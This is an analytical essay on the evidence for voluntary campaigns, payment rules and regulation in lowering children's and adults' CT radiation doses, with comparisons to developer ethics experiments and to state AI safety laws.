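Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues tested two kinds of help at 100 imaging facilities in six countries, as reported in *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Single-Component and Multicomponent Interventions*. Between November 2015 and September 2017, 864,080 adults had nearly 1.16 million CT scans at these facilities. Smith-Bindman had already studied dose feedback at University of California hospitals, but without random assignment. Her team said then that a trial could give more definitive evidence, according to ecancer's *Quest for balance in radiation leads to lower CT doses*.

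Each facility first received a feedback report comparing its doses with those of other facilities. Later it joined a fuller program, which added suggestions specific to that facility, a seven-week course on improving quality, and a forum where staff shared what had worked. AuntMinnie's *Quality improvement effort slashes CT radiation dose* mentions, for example, a suggestion to change the settings of a specific scanner to match those at the facilities with the lowest doses.

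Every facility got both kinds of help, so the researchers randomized the starting dates. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design, because a chart of who has started looks like a staircase. MedPath's *CT dose optimization standardization* gives the schedule:

| Group | Feedback | Fuller program |
|---|---|---|
| A | Week 40 | Week 68 |
| B | Week 44 | Week 74 |
| C | Week 53 | Week 81 |

By week 50, groups A and B had received their feedback and group C had not. If doses fell in A and B but not in C, the feedback was probably the cause, because a general trend toward lower doses would have affected all three. The design also makes it easier to recruit hospitals, since all of them eventually get the feedback.

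The trial is weaker evidence here because the groups started so close together. There were only 13 weeks when some facilities had feedback and others had none, and the same is true of the fuller program. Much of the result therefore comes from comparing earlier and later doses at the same facilities, with a statistical adjustment for trends. A trial that left some facilities without help for the whole two years would have been more convincing.

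Feedback alone lowered doses modestly. After the fuller program, the changes were larger:

| Scan | Fall in the share of high-dose scans, by effective dose | Mean effective dose (mSv) | Mean organ dose (mGy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest and abdomen together | 30% | 14.9 to 12.9 | 70.7 to 40.6 (lung) |
| Head | 17% | 1.7 to 1.7 | 89.3 to 81.8 |
| Abdomen | 10% | 14.7 to 13.9 | 62.6 to 50.4 |
| Chest | 4% | 7.1 to 6.8 | 29.3 to 25.6 |

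The percentages are relative. In absolute terms, the share of scans with a high effective dose fell by 1.1 to 7.9 percentage points. When the researchers defined a high dose by the radiation to individual organs, the share fell by 23 to 58 percent, or 6.0 to 17.2 percentage points.

In combined scans of the chest and abdomen, the lung and colon doses each fell by more than 40 percent, while the effective dose fell by about 14 percent. Effective dose averages over many organs, but the lung and colon have two of the largest weights, so averaging does not easily explain the gap. The researchers may have calculated the two measures differently. A hospital deciding whether to copy the program should probably expect reductions closer to the smaller figures.

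The lower doses did not noticeably spoil the images. Radiologists and technologists rated about 93 percent of scans acceptable both before and after.

UCSF's *Simple Techniques Could Lead to Thousands of Fewer Cancers from CT Scans* (2020) reports the researchers' estimate that such reductions could prevent 6,000 cancers a year in the United States. The estimate assumes that other hospitals would respond as well as those in the trial, which had joined a research network and already used software to monitor their doses. A hospital that has never looked at its doses may have more to gain from the program but is also less likely to sign up.

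The patients were also all adults. General hospitals probably have more room to improve their children's scans, but many scan so few children that a feedback report would mostly show chance variation. Advice on settings should be less affected, because a pediatric protocol works the same way whether a hospital uses it twice a month or 200 times.

### When hospitals decline the help

Christopher Moore of Yale and colleagues ran a randomized trial with a more ordinary control group. They wanted hospitals to use less radiation when looking for kidney stones, which doctors can find on a low-dose scan. Medical Dialogues reports that they chose 314 facilities from a dose registry and offered 155 of them, selected at random, training modules, a personal consultation and recommended protocols.

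Yee's *Reduced-dose CT effective for evaluating kidney stones* gives results for 192 facilities. Of the 96 that received the offer, only 25 took part. The table shows the average dose-length product, the scanner dose index multiplied by the length of the scan. The last row combines the two groups that received the offer, counting each facility equally.

| Facilities | 2015 (mGy·cm) | 2017 | 2019 |
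|---|---|---|---|
| No offer (96) | 691 | 662 | 649 |
| Offer, took part (25) | 689 | 582 | 593 |
| Offer, did not take part (71) | 663 | 654 | 649 |
| Everyone with an offer (96) | 670 | 635 | 634 |

The 25 facilities that took part lowered their dose by 16 percent in two years and kept most of the reduction. But they chose to take part and may have been the facilities most eager to improve. Only the offer was randomized, so the fair comparison is between all the facilities that received it and all those that did not. By 2019 the dose had fallen by about 5 percent among facilities that received the offer and 6 percent among those that did not, so the offer made no visible difference to the average.

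The facilities that turned down the help also improved less than those that were never offered it, as we would expect if the participants were already the most likely to improve. The help may still have worked for some participants, since an effect on a quarter of facilities is easy to miss in an average. For a voluntary campaign, the low uptake is the more worrying result, because about three quarters of the facilities turned down free advice even though they were already reporting their doses to a registry.

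### Local campaigns without a control group

In the kidney stone trial, facilities that were offered no help lowered their dose by 4 percent in two years. If the study had followed only the participants, that 4 percent would have looked like part of the program's effect. This is the basic problem with before-and-after studies, the design used in most studies of children's CT campaigns.

Like a general trend, another change that coincides with the campaign can make a before-and-after comparison misleading, and so can a change in how hospitals record patients. Hospitals with unusually high rates also tend to move back toward the average even without a campaign, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

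#### Arkansas

Staff from AFMC, a nonprofit that works to improve health care, visited emergency departments across Arkansas to teach the staff there about radiation. They left laminated brochures for these staff and for families, and urged doctors to check whether a child had already had a CT scan. *Impact of a statewide computed tomography scan educational campaign on radiation dose* (Nabaweesi, Akmyradov and colleagues, 2021) compared injured children transferred to the state's top pediatric trauma center before the visits with those transferred after.

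At the transferring hospitals, the median effective dose fell 26 percent, from 3.80 to 2.80 mSv. The dose for a head scan fell from 3.27 to 2.45 mSv and for an abdominal scan from 7.2 to 4.13 mSv. Children were also less likely to have a repeat scan after some kinds of transfer.

A shared online image archive came into use during the same period. It let doctors at the trauma center see earlier scans, which could easily explain fewer repeats. The archive and the visits are both less obvious explanations for the lower dose per scan, since the visits were aimed at emergency staff, who don't normally choose the scanner's settings. Newer scanners or better protocols might explain the lower dose, but the researchers had no data on equipment.

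The samples were small and not quite comparable. The dose comparison used 394 scans from 2010 to 2013 and 220 from 2015. Only 51 percent of the earlier scans on file were eligible for the study, compared with 71 percent of the later ones, so the two sets may represent different hospitals. The paper also dates the campaign to 2013 in one place and 2014 in others. If the visits took place in 2013, some of the "before" scans came after them. Nabaweesi and colleagues conclude that the campaign contributed to the decline but concede that they are "not on solid footing" in crediting it.

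#### New Jersey

In 2016 the New Jersey Hospital Association ran a more focused program, which used lectures and training sessions at emergency departments to promote the PECARN rule, the checklist for deciding which children with a head injury need a CT scan. Leva and colleagues found that 61 hospitals then reduced CT use for mild head injuries by an average of 16.5%, while six increased it by 2.9%.

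These figures are in percentage points. The average change across all 67 hospitals was a fall of 14.8 points, which matches the drop in the overall scanning rate from 34.7 percent of children in 2014–15 to 20.0 percent in 2019. That drop is a relative fall of 42 percent.

About 60 percent of the fall came in 2016, the program's first year. This suggests the program helped, but a change in diagnosis codes may be partly responsible. US hospitals switched to new codes in October 2015. The old codes that Leva and colleagues used included concussion and bleeding inside the skull. The new codes in their list cover surface injuries and unspecified head injuries, but not concussion.

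If children with concussion dropped out of the count, the scan rate would have fallen even if doctors had not changed how they ordered scans. The figures are consistent with this. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of emergency visits recorded as mild head injuries fell from 4.4 to 2.7 percent among 15- to 17-year-olds, who often get concussions from sports, but hardly changed among children under two.

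But the new codes can't explain the whole drop. Doctors scanned 21.9 percent of the under-twos in 2015 and 16.9 percent in 2016, and the rate for all ages kept falling for three more years. National rates had been flat until 2015, so an earlier downward trend is not an obvious explanation either. The program probably reduced scanning, but by less than the headline figure.

Hospitals that started with the highest rates improved the most, regardless of their type or how many children they treated. They had the most unnecessary scans to cut, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. The study also has no data on whether doctors missed any serious injuries, which people campaigning for fewer scans need to know.

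#### North Carolina and Brazil

A campaign can easily get credit for a trend, as a study of the University of North Carolina's pediatric emergency department shows. Applied Radiology's *Image Gently Has Significantly Reduced Pediatric Emergency CT* (2020) reports that between 2008 and 2017, CT scans of children under two fell by 94 percent for the neck, 88 percent for the chest, 75 percent for the abdomen and pelvis, and 44 percent for the head. Among teenagers, chest scans fell by 46 percent while abdominal scans rose by 5 percent.

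But CT use in the department peaked in 2005–06, before Image Gently began. It had also grown very fast, with chest scans increasing by 435 percent in six years, so some decline was likely once doctors reconsidered. Ultrasound use rose by 400 percent between 2008 and 2017, so ultrasound probably replaced some CT scans. The changes are real and large, but data from a single hospital with no comparison can't show how much of the change Image Gently caused.

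In Brazil, a private health care network ran a campaign in 2016–17 with referral guidelines, waiting-room videos, regular meetings and cards for parents to record their child's scans. *Impact of a radiological protection campaign in emergency paediatric radiology* (Bernardo, Morgado and colleagues, 2022) reports that referrals for imaging fell by 25 percent, or 12,906 examinations. Chest and sinus X-rays made up nearly all of the reduction, and CT accounted for only 486 examinations, about 4 percent. CT scans of children aged 9 to 12 increased.

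Of the 123 facilities that heard about the project, 46 volunteered and only 19 sent complete data. One of the 19 accounts for 54 percent of the reduction. At the other 18, referrals fell by 19 percent overall but rose at four. Facilities that had set up a radiation protection committee were more likely to send complete data, and several facilities withdrew because they lacked the resources, so the results mostly come from places with the staff and the interest to carry out the campaign.

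### Experiments with software and AI developers

Developers are easier to randomize than hospitals because a researcher can give each person different materials. But most such experiments measure only what people do in an hour, or what they say they would do.

#### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, publishes a code of ethics to guide ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code influences those decisions among 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company and chose what they would do in 11 difficult situations. About half, chosen at random, read a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong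 ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. In that situation, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would more likely than not have missed a moderate effect, such as a difference of 15 percentage points. The control group also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment shows only that the code added nothing noticeable to a general appeal. McNamara and colleagues note that several studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

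Nineteen of the students mentioned recognizing the Volkswagen story, and none of them was willing to write the software. Knowing about a real disaster may be more persuasive than reading a principle. But students weren't randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

#### A prompt inside the developer's tool

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool called DocML that shows a model card beside the developer's code. It explains what belongs in each section, links to good examples, and flags empty sections before the developer exports the card. The researchers gave 16 data scientists a model with an incomplete card and about 40 minutes to improve both. Half, chosen at random, had the tool. Everyone had heard about model cards beforehand.

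Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, for example by noting that the model used data on race, compared with none of the eight without it. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because if three of the 16 people would have mentioned ethics anyway, all three would have ended up in the DocML group by chance one time in ten.

DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The original card contradicted the code in three places. The participants with the tool corrected nine errors in total, and the other group corrected ten. A prompt can remind developers of a subject they would have left out, but it doesn't make them check the existing text.

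#### Adding model cards to existing models

Liang and colleagues tested whether a good model card attracts users. They chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had almost no documentation, and a member of the research team who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each, taking about 40 minutes per model. They then compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models whose documentation they left alone.

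The results varied with the week in which models received cards. Downloads rose by 29 percent (confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 percent) for 16 models that received cards in mid-November 2022, while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads rose by only 2.2 percent for 26 models that received cards a week earlier, almost exactly as much as in the comparison group.

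Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the earlier group. But the holiday also fell within three weeks of the later uploads and should have affected the comparison models too. Small samples and wide variation in downloads are a more likely explanation, and they mean the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a substantial increase.

Even a clear increase would not mean that people used the models more safely. The cards contained instructions as well as warnings, and users may have wanted the instructions. Of the 18 cards of popular models that Wu and colleagues read, 17 had a code example and 12 discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse.

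The experiment also didn't test whether developers will write better cards, since the research team wrote all of them.

### Which components have causal support

Practical help combined with feedback has the best evidence, because doses at the 100 facilities fell further after the fuller program than after feedback alone. The trial can't show whether the advice, the course or the shared experience caused the further drop, or whether any of them would have lowered doses without the feedback that came first. The fuller program probably didn't do better just because it had more components. *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions* describes a review of imaging for muscle and bone conditions, in which single measures did better than no intervention in 12 of 14 comparisons and combinations did so in 14 of 20.

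Specific advice is a more plausible reason. In Mie prefecture in Japan, researchers sent each hospital feedback tailored to its scanner. About a year later, radiation from CT scans of the heart's arteries was 40 percent lower, according to *Impact of tailored feedback on optimization and radiation dose reduction*. The hospitals achieved this with little new equipment. The study had no control group, but its result agrees with the trial.

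Feedback by itself has consistent support, although its effects may be small. The same overview of reviews includes another review, which drew on 235 studies. In that review, feedback outperformed no intervention in all seven comparisons, and distributing educational materials did so in seven of 11. These counts do not measure the size of the improvements.

Feedback may do more when it goes to the person who makes the decision. Leva and colleagues cite a program at Boston Children's Hospital in which the share of children with minor head injuries who got CT scans fell from 21 to 15 percent after the hospital adopted the PECARN rule, and to 9 percent after it added feedback to individual doctors. This program had no control group either.

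Changing the tools people use is promising, but the experiments on it are weaker. *Optimising Urinary Tract CT Scans for Renal Colic* reports that the share of kidney stone scans covering too much of the body fell from 64 to 29 percent after staff at a UK hospital began using a pre-filled form that stated where the scan should begin. However, the hospital checked only about 50 scans each time and introduced training and posters along with the form. Still, a changed tool also reaches people who would decline advice, as most facilities did in the kidney stone trial.

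Exhortation and codes have the least evidence behind them. The comparisons of educational materials suggest that general education may help doctors somewhat, but the ACM experiment found no sign that a code changes developers' decisions. Campaigners still rely heavily on such measures because they are cheap. In *Interventions to reduce low-value imaging*, a systematic review of attempts to cut unnecessary scans, education and guidelines were the most common measures, with 28 studies each.

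A large AI company could test the more promising measures on its own teams. It could send every team regular reports comparing its safety testing with other teams', and later offer specialist help, choosing each team's starting date for each measure at random. The company could then check its records to see whether teams finished more tests before release. It should count the teams that declined the help along with those that accepted it.

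## How much of the change came from law and payment rules

The trial of dose feedback at 100 facilities ran from November 2015 to September 2017. During the trial, Medicare began paying less for CT scans on outdated scanners, so the American facilities had a second reason to change. Much of the evidence on CT doses since 2012 has the same problem, because from that year on a state, an accreditor and then Congress began to require measures that Image Gently and the manufacturers had been promoting as voluntary.

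### US rules on CT dose

| Date | Rule | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | The FDA urges hospitals to adjust scanners to a child's size | Nobody |
| 2010 | The FDA asks manufacturers for dose warnings and clearer instructions | Nobody |
| July 2012 | California requires facilities to record the dose of each CT scan | The state |
| July 2015 | The Joint Commission sets standards for CT in the hospitals it accredits | The Joint Commission |
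| January 2016 | Medicare pays 5 percent less for scans on scanners below the XR-29 standard | Medicare |
| January 2017 | The cut rises to 15 percent | Medicare |

Image Gently launched in January 2008, before any rule in the table that somebody could enforce.

California passed its law after the FDA announced overdoses in 2009 and, in a separate case, a California hospital scanned a child for about an hour. The law requires facilities to put the dose in the patient's record and report serious overdoses to the state, but it sets no limit for an ordinary scan. Comparing California's doses with other states' before and after 2012 would be a good test of the law, but the national dose registry opened only in 2011, so it has little data from before the change.

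The Joint Commission is a private organization that accredits most US hospitals, and many of them rely on its approval to qualify for Medicare payments. From July 2015, its standards required hospitals to record the dose of every CT scan, review their protocols regularly and have a physicist test each scanner yearly. They also required yearly training for technologists in the methods taught by Image Gently and Image Wisely. Because the standards included the campaigns' teaching, nobody can cleanly separate the campaigns' effect on later improvements from that of the standards.

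The Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014 introduced the payment cut (24x7, 2015). Congress made full payment conditional on XR-29, the manufacturers' 2013 standard for features that help control the dose, about a year after the standard was published. The cut applies only to the technical part of the payment, which covers the equipment and its staff (American College of Radiology, *XR29 Standard and How It Will Affect CT Billing and Reimbursement*, 2015). The radiologist's fee for reading the scan stays the same.

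If Medicare paid $100 for the technical part of a scan, a hospital that did 3,000 such scans a year on an old scanner would lose $15,000 in 2016 and $45,000 a year from 2017. This loss is a good reason to buy a software upgrade but a weak reason to buy a new scanner, which can cost several hundred thousand dollars.

Medicare covers very few children, so its payment cut hardly affected children's hospitals. But a general hospital normally scans adults and children on the same machine. If it upgraded the machine to protect its Medicare income, its child patients got the new features too, whether or not the staff had heard of Image Gently. The payment rule could therefore lead to upgrades at the hospitals that the campaign had the most trouble reaching.

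### What the payment cut left out

In August 2015, 36 percent of respondents to a survey by the Association for Medical Imaging Management expected to miss the XR-29 standard if it took effect on schedule (Imaging Technology News, 2015). Manufacturers had published the standard two years earlier, and Medicare's penalty was less than five months away. Diagnostic Imaging's *Why Your Technology Needs to be Compliant With New CT Dose Standards* gives a similar estimate: Gail Rodriguez, the director of the manufacturers' association, said about a third of outpatient scanners would have to be replaced. The American College of Radiology asked for a 12-month delay in enforcement so that hospitals and software companies could adjust their billing systems, but Medicare went ahead on time.

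These figures suggest that the standard would have spread more slowly without the penalty, though they don't show that the penalty caused every upgrade. Diagnostic Imaging also describes a New Jersey radiology group that had decided to replace two of its seven scanners before XR-29 came out.

The law also has a large gap. It covers hospital outpatient departments and free-standing imaging centers but not inpatients. According to Sandra Katanick, who ran an accrediting organization, the patients in the 2009 overdoses were inpatients, so the law would not have applied to the accident that did the most to bring about the standard. The Joint Commission praised XR-29 but had no plans to require it.

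A hospital could even comply by moving its old scanner out of the outpatient department. Ken Denison of GE Healthcare said that putting a compliant scanner there could be an option, and 24x7 also mentioned rotating equipment to other parts of the hospital. Outpatients would then get the safer machine and inpatients the older one, with no improvement overall.

The part of XR-29 most relevant to children is the requirement that scanners come with pediatric protocols. Rodriguez said that pediatric radiologists had pushed for it, so the campaigners' concern did reach federal law through the manufacturers. But Donald Frush, one of the campaign's leaders, pointed out that a manufacturer could in theory comply with a single set of protocols for a five-year-old. The scanner's owner would then receive full payment even if the scanner had no suitable settings for a baby or a 12-year-old.

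A scanner that meets the standard can still give high doses, because the law covers only the scanner's features. Medicare paid the same for a scan at a child-size dose as for one at three times that dose.

### Which changes came before the rules

| Measured change | Period | Enforceable rules from the table above |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner dose index for children's head scans in Washington State fell by a third | 2008–09 to 2012 | None |
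| Share of emergency visits with a CT scan at 32 children's hospitals fell from 3.9 to 2.9 percent | 2009 to 2014 | California's only |
| Dose for kidney stone scans fell 4 percent at facilities offered no help | 2015 to 2017 | Joint Commission and Medicare rules began |
| High-end doses for common adult scans fell 21.8 percent | 2014 to 2025 | Joint Commission and Medicare rules began |

The accreditation standards and the payment cut came too late to have caused the first two changes. The decline in scanning at children's hospitals had stopped by 2014, before either began. None of the rules covers whether a child needs a scan, so they were also unlikely to affect the number of scans.

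The fall in doses in Washington is the best evidence that they can drop without legal force, despite the small first sample. But it doesn't show how much the campaign contributed, because between the two surveys the FDA announced the overdoses, Congress held a hearing and newspapers covered both. Managers may have expected regulation and acted before it came.

The kidney stone figures come from the trial's control group, so they roughly show the effect of the payment cut alone. Unless something else was pushing doses up, the cut lowered them by at most 4 percent at these facilities by 2017. It may have had a larger effect elsewhere, since hospitals that already sent their doses to a registry probably had fairly modern scanners.

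The largest of the four samples is also the hardest to interpret. UW Medicine's *CT scan radiation doses fell substantially in past decade* describes a study that compared more than 5.2 million adult scans done in 2025 at 592 US facilities with a smaller set from 2014. Diagnostic Imaging's *'Moving in the Right Direction' with CT Radiation Dosing* (2026) specifies that the 21.8 percent fall was in diagnostic reference levels, which conventionally mark the dose that three quarters of facilities stay below. The "achievable dose," which usually marks the dose at the middle facility, fell by only 9.3 percent.

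High doses fell more than twice as much as typical ones, which suggests that the facilities with the highest doses were catching up with the rest. Enforceable rules would produce that pattern, because they put the most pressure on hospitals that had done nothing, but so would the ordinary retirement of old scanners. Kalpana Kanal, one of the researchers, credited accreditation, training, better scanners and settings adjusted to the patient's size. All four improved over the same years, and the data offer no way to separate their effects.

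These dates let us divide the credit by period at most. Image Gently and the publicity around it probably deserve some credit for improvements up to about 2012, when hospitals were under little other pressure to improve. After 2015 the campaign, the rules and the new scanners worked together, and the evidence doesn't show that any one of them caused the decline.

### The dispute over Medicare's dose measure

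The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has also tried to judge hospitals by the radiation doses they give. It funded a quality measure for adult CT. Rebecca Smith-Bindman's team at the University of California, San Francisco developed the measure, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. Smith-Bindman also co-founded Alara Imaging, which makes software for reporting the measure.

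The measure sorts each adult scan into one of 18 categories. A scan fails if its dose, adjusted for the patient's size, is above the limit for its category, or if the image is too grainy. The hospital's score is the percentage of its scans that fail. Counting grainy images stops a hospital from improving its score by cutting the dose until the scans are useless. The measure leaves out children, but a hospital that had set up the software for adults would presumably find it easier to check children's scans too.

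Hospitals could report voluntarily from 2025, and CMS planned to make reporting mandatory for outpatient departments in 2027. A hospital that fails to report a mandatory outpatient measure loses 2 percentage points of its yearly payment increase. If Medicare pays it $50 million a year for outpatient care, the loss is about $1 million, far more than an old scanner would cost it under the XR-29 rule. The penalty is for failing to report, so a hospital that reported high doses would pay no penalty.

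CMS proposed in July 2025 to keep reporting voluntary and finalized the decision that November, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). The inpatient and physician versions were already optional, so no US hospital now has to report the measure.

#### The case against a mandate

The American College of Radiology, one of Image Gently's four founders, supported the change. According to JUCM, it had objected to the cost and paperwork from the beginning. In 2025 the college urged its members to write to CMS in favor of keeping the measure voluntary indefinitely. It argued that the measure burdened hospitals financially and technically, and that some lacked the necessary technology. It pointed to Image Gently, Image Wisely and its own dose registry as proof of its commitment to safety.

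Applied Radiology's *CMS Proposes Ongoing Voluntary Status for CT Radiation Dose Quality Measure* (2025) cites objections from research in two radiology journals, which found it unclear how the measure should treat scans covering several parts of the body and how a hospital could appeal a result it thought was wrong. Hospitals also have to convert scanner data into a form the measure's software can read, and keep the data secure while doing so.

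The medical physicists' association, another founder of Image Gently, opposed mandatory reporting of what it called "a flawed quality measure" (AAPM's *CMS Proposes Voluntary Reporting of the Excessive Radiation Quality Measure*). This objection deserves more weight than a complaint about cost, because physicists would have to explain the scores.

#### The case for a mandate

Smith-Bindman told Applied Radiology that many hospitals would not report if they didn't have to. She called this "such a backslide because that's what's really driving adoption." UCSF's *CMS-funded Computed Tomography Quality Measure* argues that the need is great, because one hospital may give ten times the dose that another gives for the same type of scan, and nobody oversees the difference.

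In an interview with KFF Health News, she also said that doses "keep going up." In Kanal's figures, the dose from a typical adult scan fell, at least at hospitals that share their data. The total radiation Americans get from CT may still have risen, because they have many more scans than they used to. The argument for a mandate rests mainly on the tenfold differences between hospitals, which could persist even as the average dose falls.

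Past responses to voluntary programs support the prediction that many hospitals will not report. In the kidney stone trial, about three quarters of the facilities turned down free advice, and most children's hospitals had not joined the dose registry by the time of Strauss's study. The hospitals that do report will probably be the more careful ones, so the public scores will make the country's hospitals look better than they are.

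#### What happened in 2026

In the text of the 2025 rule, which Jafari posted to a mailing list for medical physicists, CMS wrote that it expected to propose a starting date for a mandate in its rule for 2027. Christianson (2026), in *ExRad eCQM update*, reminded colleagues on the same list in January that CMS still meant to make the measure mandatory.

The proposal for 2027, released on July 2, 2026, set no date for making the CT measure mandatory. The American College of Radiology's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System Proposed Rule* (2026) noted that the proposal contained no new imaging measures. A summary published by the California Hospital Association (2026) lists the CT measure as voluntary up to the 2032 payment year, which depends on scans done in 2030. CMS also proposed to audit the accuracy of hospitals' electronic reports for mandatory measures only,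 so it would not check the CT scores.

CMS finalized the 2027 rule in early November, softening its main proposals but keeping them largely intact (Muoio, 2026, *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*). CMS had not proposed a mandate, which would first have to go through public comment, so the earliest realistic opportunity for one is now the 2028 rule.

Both sides have a financial interest. The college's members would have to pay for reporting, and the college runs its own registry, while Smith-Bindman's company could gain customers. The technical objections seem good enough to justify a delay of a year or two, since a score that hospitals can't trust or appeal would discredit the effort, but they don't justify an indefinite delay. The first voluntary reports, on scans from 2025, were due to become public in 2026. Low participation by hospitals would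 be strong evidence for Smith-Bindman's side.

### What state AI laws take over from voluntary practice

No federal law requires AI companies to test their most capable models before release, but three states have passed laws on the largest developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Each builds on things that some companies were already doing:

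| Practice | Before the laws | What the laws add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Companies published them if they wanted to | Large developers have to publish one |
| Incident reports | Companies chose what to disclose | Reports to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Whistleblowing | Companies wrote their own policies | California forbids retaliation against certain employees |
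| Outside checks | Companies invited evaluators if they wanted to | Illinois requires an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Penalties | Bad publicity | Fines of up to $1 million for a violation in California and for a first violation in New York |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

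#### Frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and most of its main American rivals followed before any law required it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false statements about them. This addresses one weakness of voluntary promises, which is that a company could break them quietly and without penalty.

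But the company still writes the framework. California requires it to cover certain subjects, such as how the company judges catastrophic risks, but does not specify which tests a model must pass. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives a reason. So the law would not have stopped the four companies that, by the summer of 2026, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. It may even encourage vague frameworks, since a company that promises less can be fined for fewer things.

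#### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting departs further from what companies did before, because companies are least likely to volunteer bad news. But California defines critical incidents narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury caused by losing control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most near misses fall outside all four categories, although other developers could often learn the most from them.

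SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal way to report concerns, which is part of what the Right to Warn letter asked for in 2024. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so an engineer who tells one about a skipped test has no clear protection under this law, even though companies are now inviting evaluators in.

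#### Audits and fines

The Illinois audits could fill the largest gap in the evidence about AI developers if auditors check the companies' internal records of safety tests. If auditors check only whether the paperwork is complete, the audits will add little to the existing scorecards.

The fines are small for the companies they cover. The laws' main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of revenue. A single fine would not deter a company that expects to earn more than that by releasing a model a week early, though the company might worry about repeated violations and its reputation.

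None of these laws has a measured effect yet. SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months, and the other two haven't started.

### Whether voluntary action helps or delays regulation

Voluntary practice can make a law easier to pass by showing that a requirement is feasible and giving lawmakers a text to copy. Congress adopted XR-29, a scanner standard, about a year after manufacturers published it. It could not have acted that quickly if officials had needed to design the standard themselves. California similarly built on AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill that would have required outside audits. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that mostly required the leading companies to do things they said they already did.

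Companies that follow a practice also have a reason to want a law that binds their rivals. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that without a legal requirement, companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. The scanner manufacturers had reason to welcome the payment cut because it gave hospitals an incentive to buy new scanners.

The opposing argument is that organizations act voluntarily to avoid regulation. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens have to spend time and money to win a law, so an industry can prevent one by cleaning up just enough that the effort no longer seems worthwhile. They found that American companies reduced toxic emissions more where environmental groups had more members, which fits the idea that companies respond to the threat of regulation. In the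 model, voluntary action can leave everyone better off, because the public gets some improvement without spending time and money on a political fight, though it gets less than the law would have required.

Some events in both fields fit this account. Manufacturers announced their dose warning system the day before a congressional hearing. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a voluntary European code of practice or a voluntary safety agreement with a federal agency. The White House accord of September 2026 may also reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

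The dispute over the Medicare measure is less clear-cut. The American College of Radiology mentioned Image Gently when it opposed a mandate, but did not argue that the campaign made one unnecessary. CMS's own reasons were cost and feasibility, which hospitals would have raised even without Image Gently. The campaign probably made the college a more credible opponent without deciding the outcome.

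A better explanation for the different outcomes is what each rule would have revealed. XR-29 called for hospitals to own equipment that manufacturers were already selling, and Congress adopted it quickly. The Medicare measure would have shown which hospitals give too much radiation, and it has stalled. The first AI laws to pass likewise require companies to publish documents that most of them already had. Audit requirements came later and in only one state, though audits could expose differences between those documents and what the companies do.

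Voluntary practice also tends to limit what later law requires. XR-29 did not include the size-specific dose display that Image Gently's physicists had asked for in 2008, so the payment rule did not require it. SB 53 has no minimum standard for safety tests, and neither did the frameworks it was modeled on.

Regulators could reduce the risk of delay by setting out at the start when a voluntary measure would become mandatory. CMS, for example, could keep its CT measure voluntary as long as at least 80 percent of outpatient departments report it, and make it mandatory if the share is lower after two years. Hospitals that prefer a voluntary system would then have a reason to persuade others to take part.

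## Other industries, and how far the CT evidence applies to AI

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Image Gently with AI development, so any lesson from one for the other depends on how alike the two fields are. Frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models, differ from hospitals in most of the ways that matter to a campaign:

| | Children's CT | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
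| Agreed number for the harm | Radiation dose, with an uncertain but usable link to cancer | None |
| Cost of the safer practice | Some staff time and a grainier image | Anything from minutes of work to months of sales |
| Who gets hurt | The hospital's own patient | Users, and people who never chose to use the system |
| Organizations that have to act | Thousands of hospitals and imaging centers | Perhaps a dozen companies |
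| Who sets the defaults | The manufacturer, then the hospital | The company that built the model |
| Licensed practitioners | Radiologists, and technologists in most US states | None |
| Refusing an employer | A license and a duty to the patient give some support | Depends on how hard the person is to replace |

The hardest difference to overcome is that AI safety has no agreed numerical measure. People disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about how to judge a drug or the airworthiness of a plane, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). In discussing a proposed federal framework for AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, similarly found no agreed way to evaluate whether a model could escape human control, or help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

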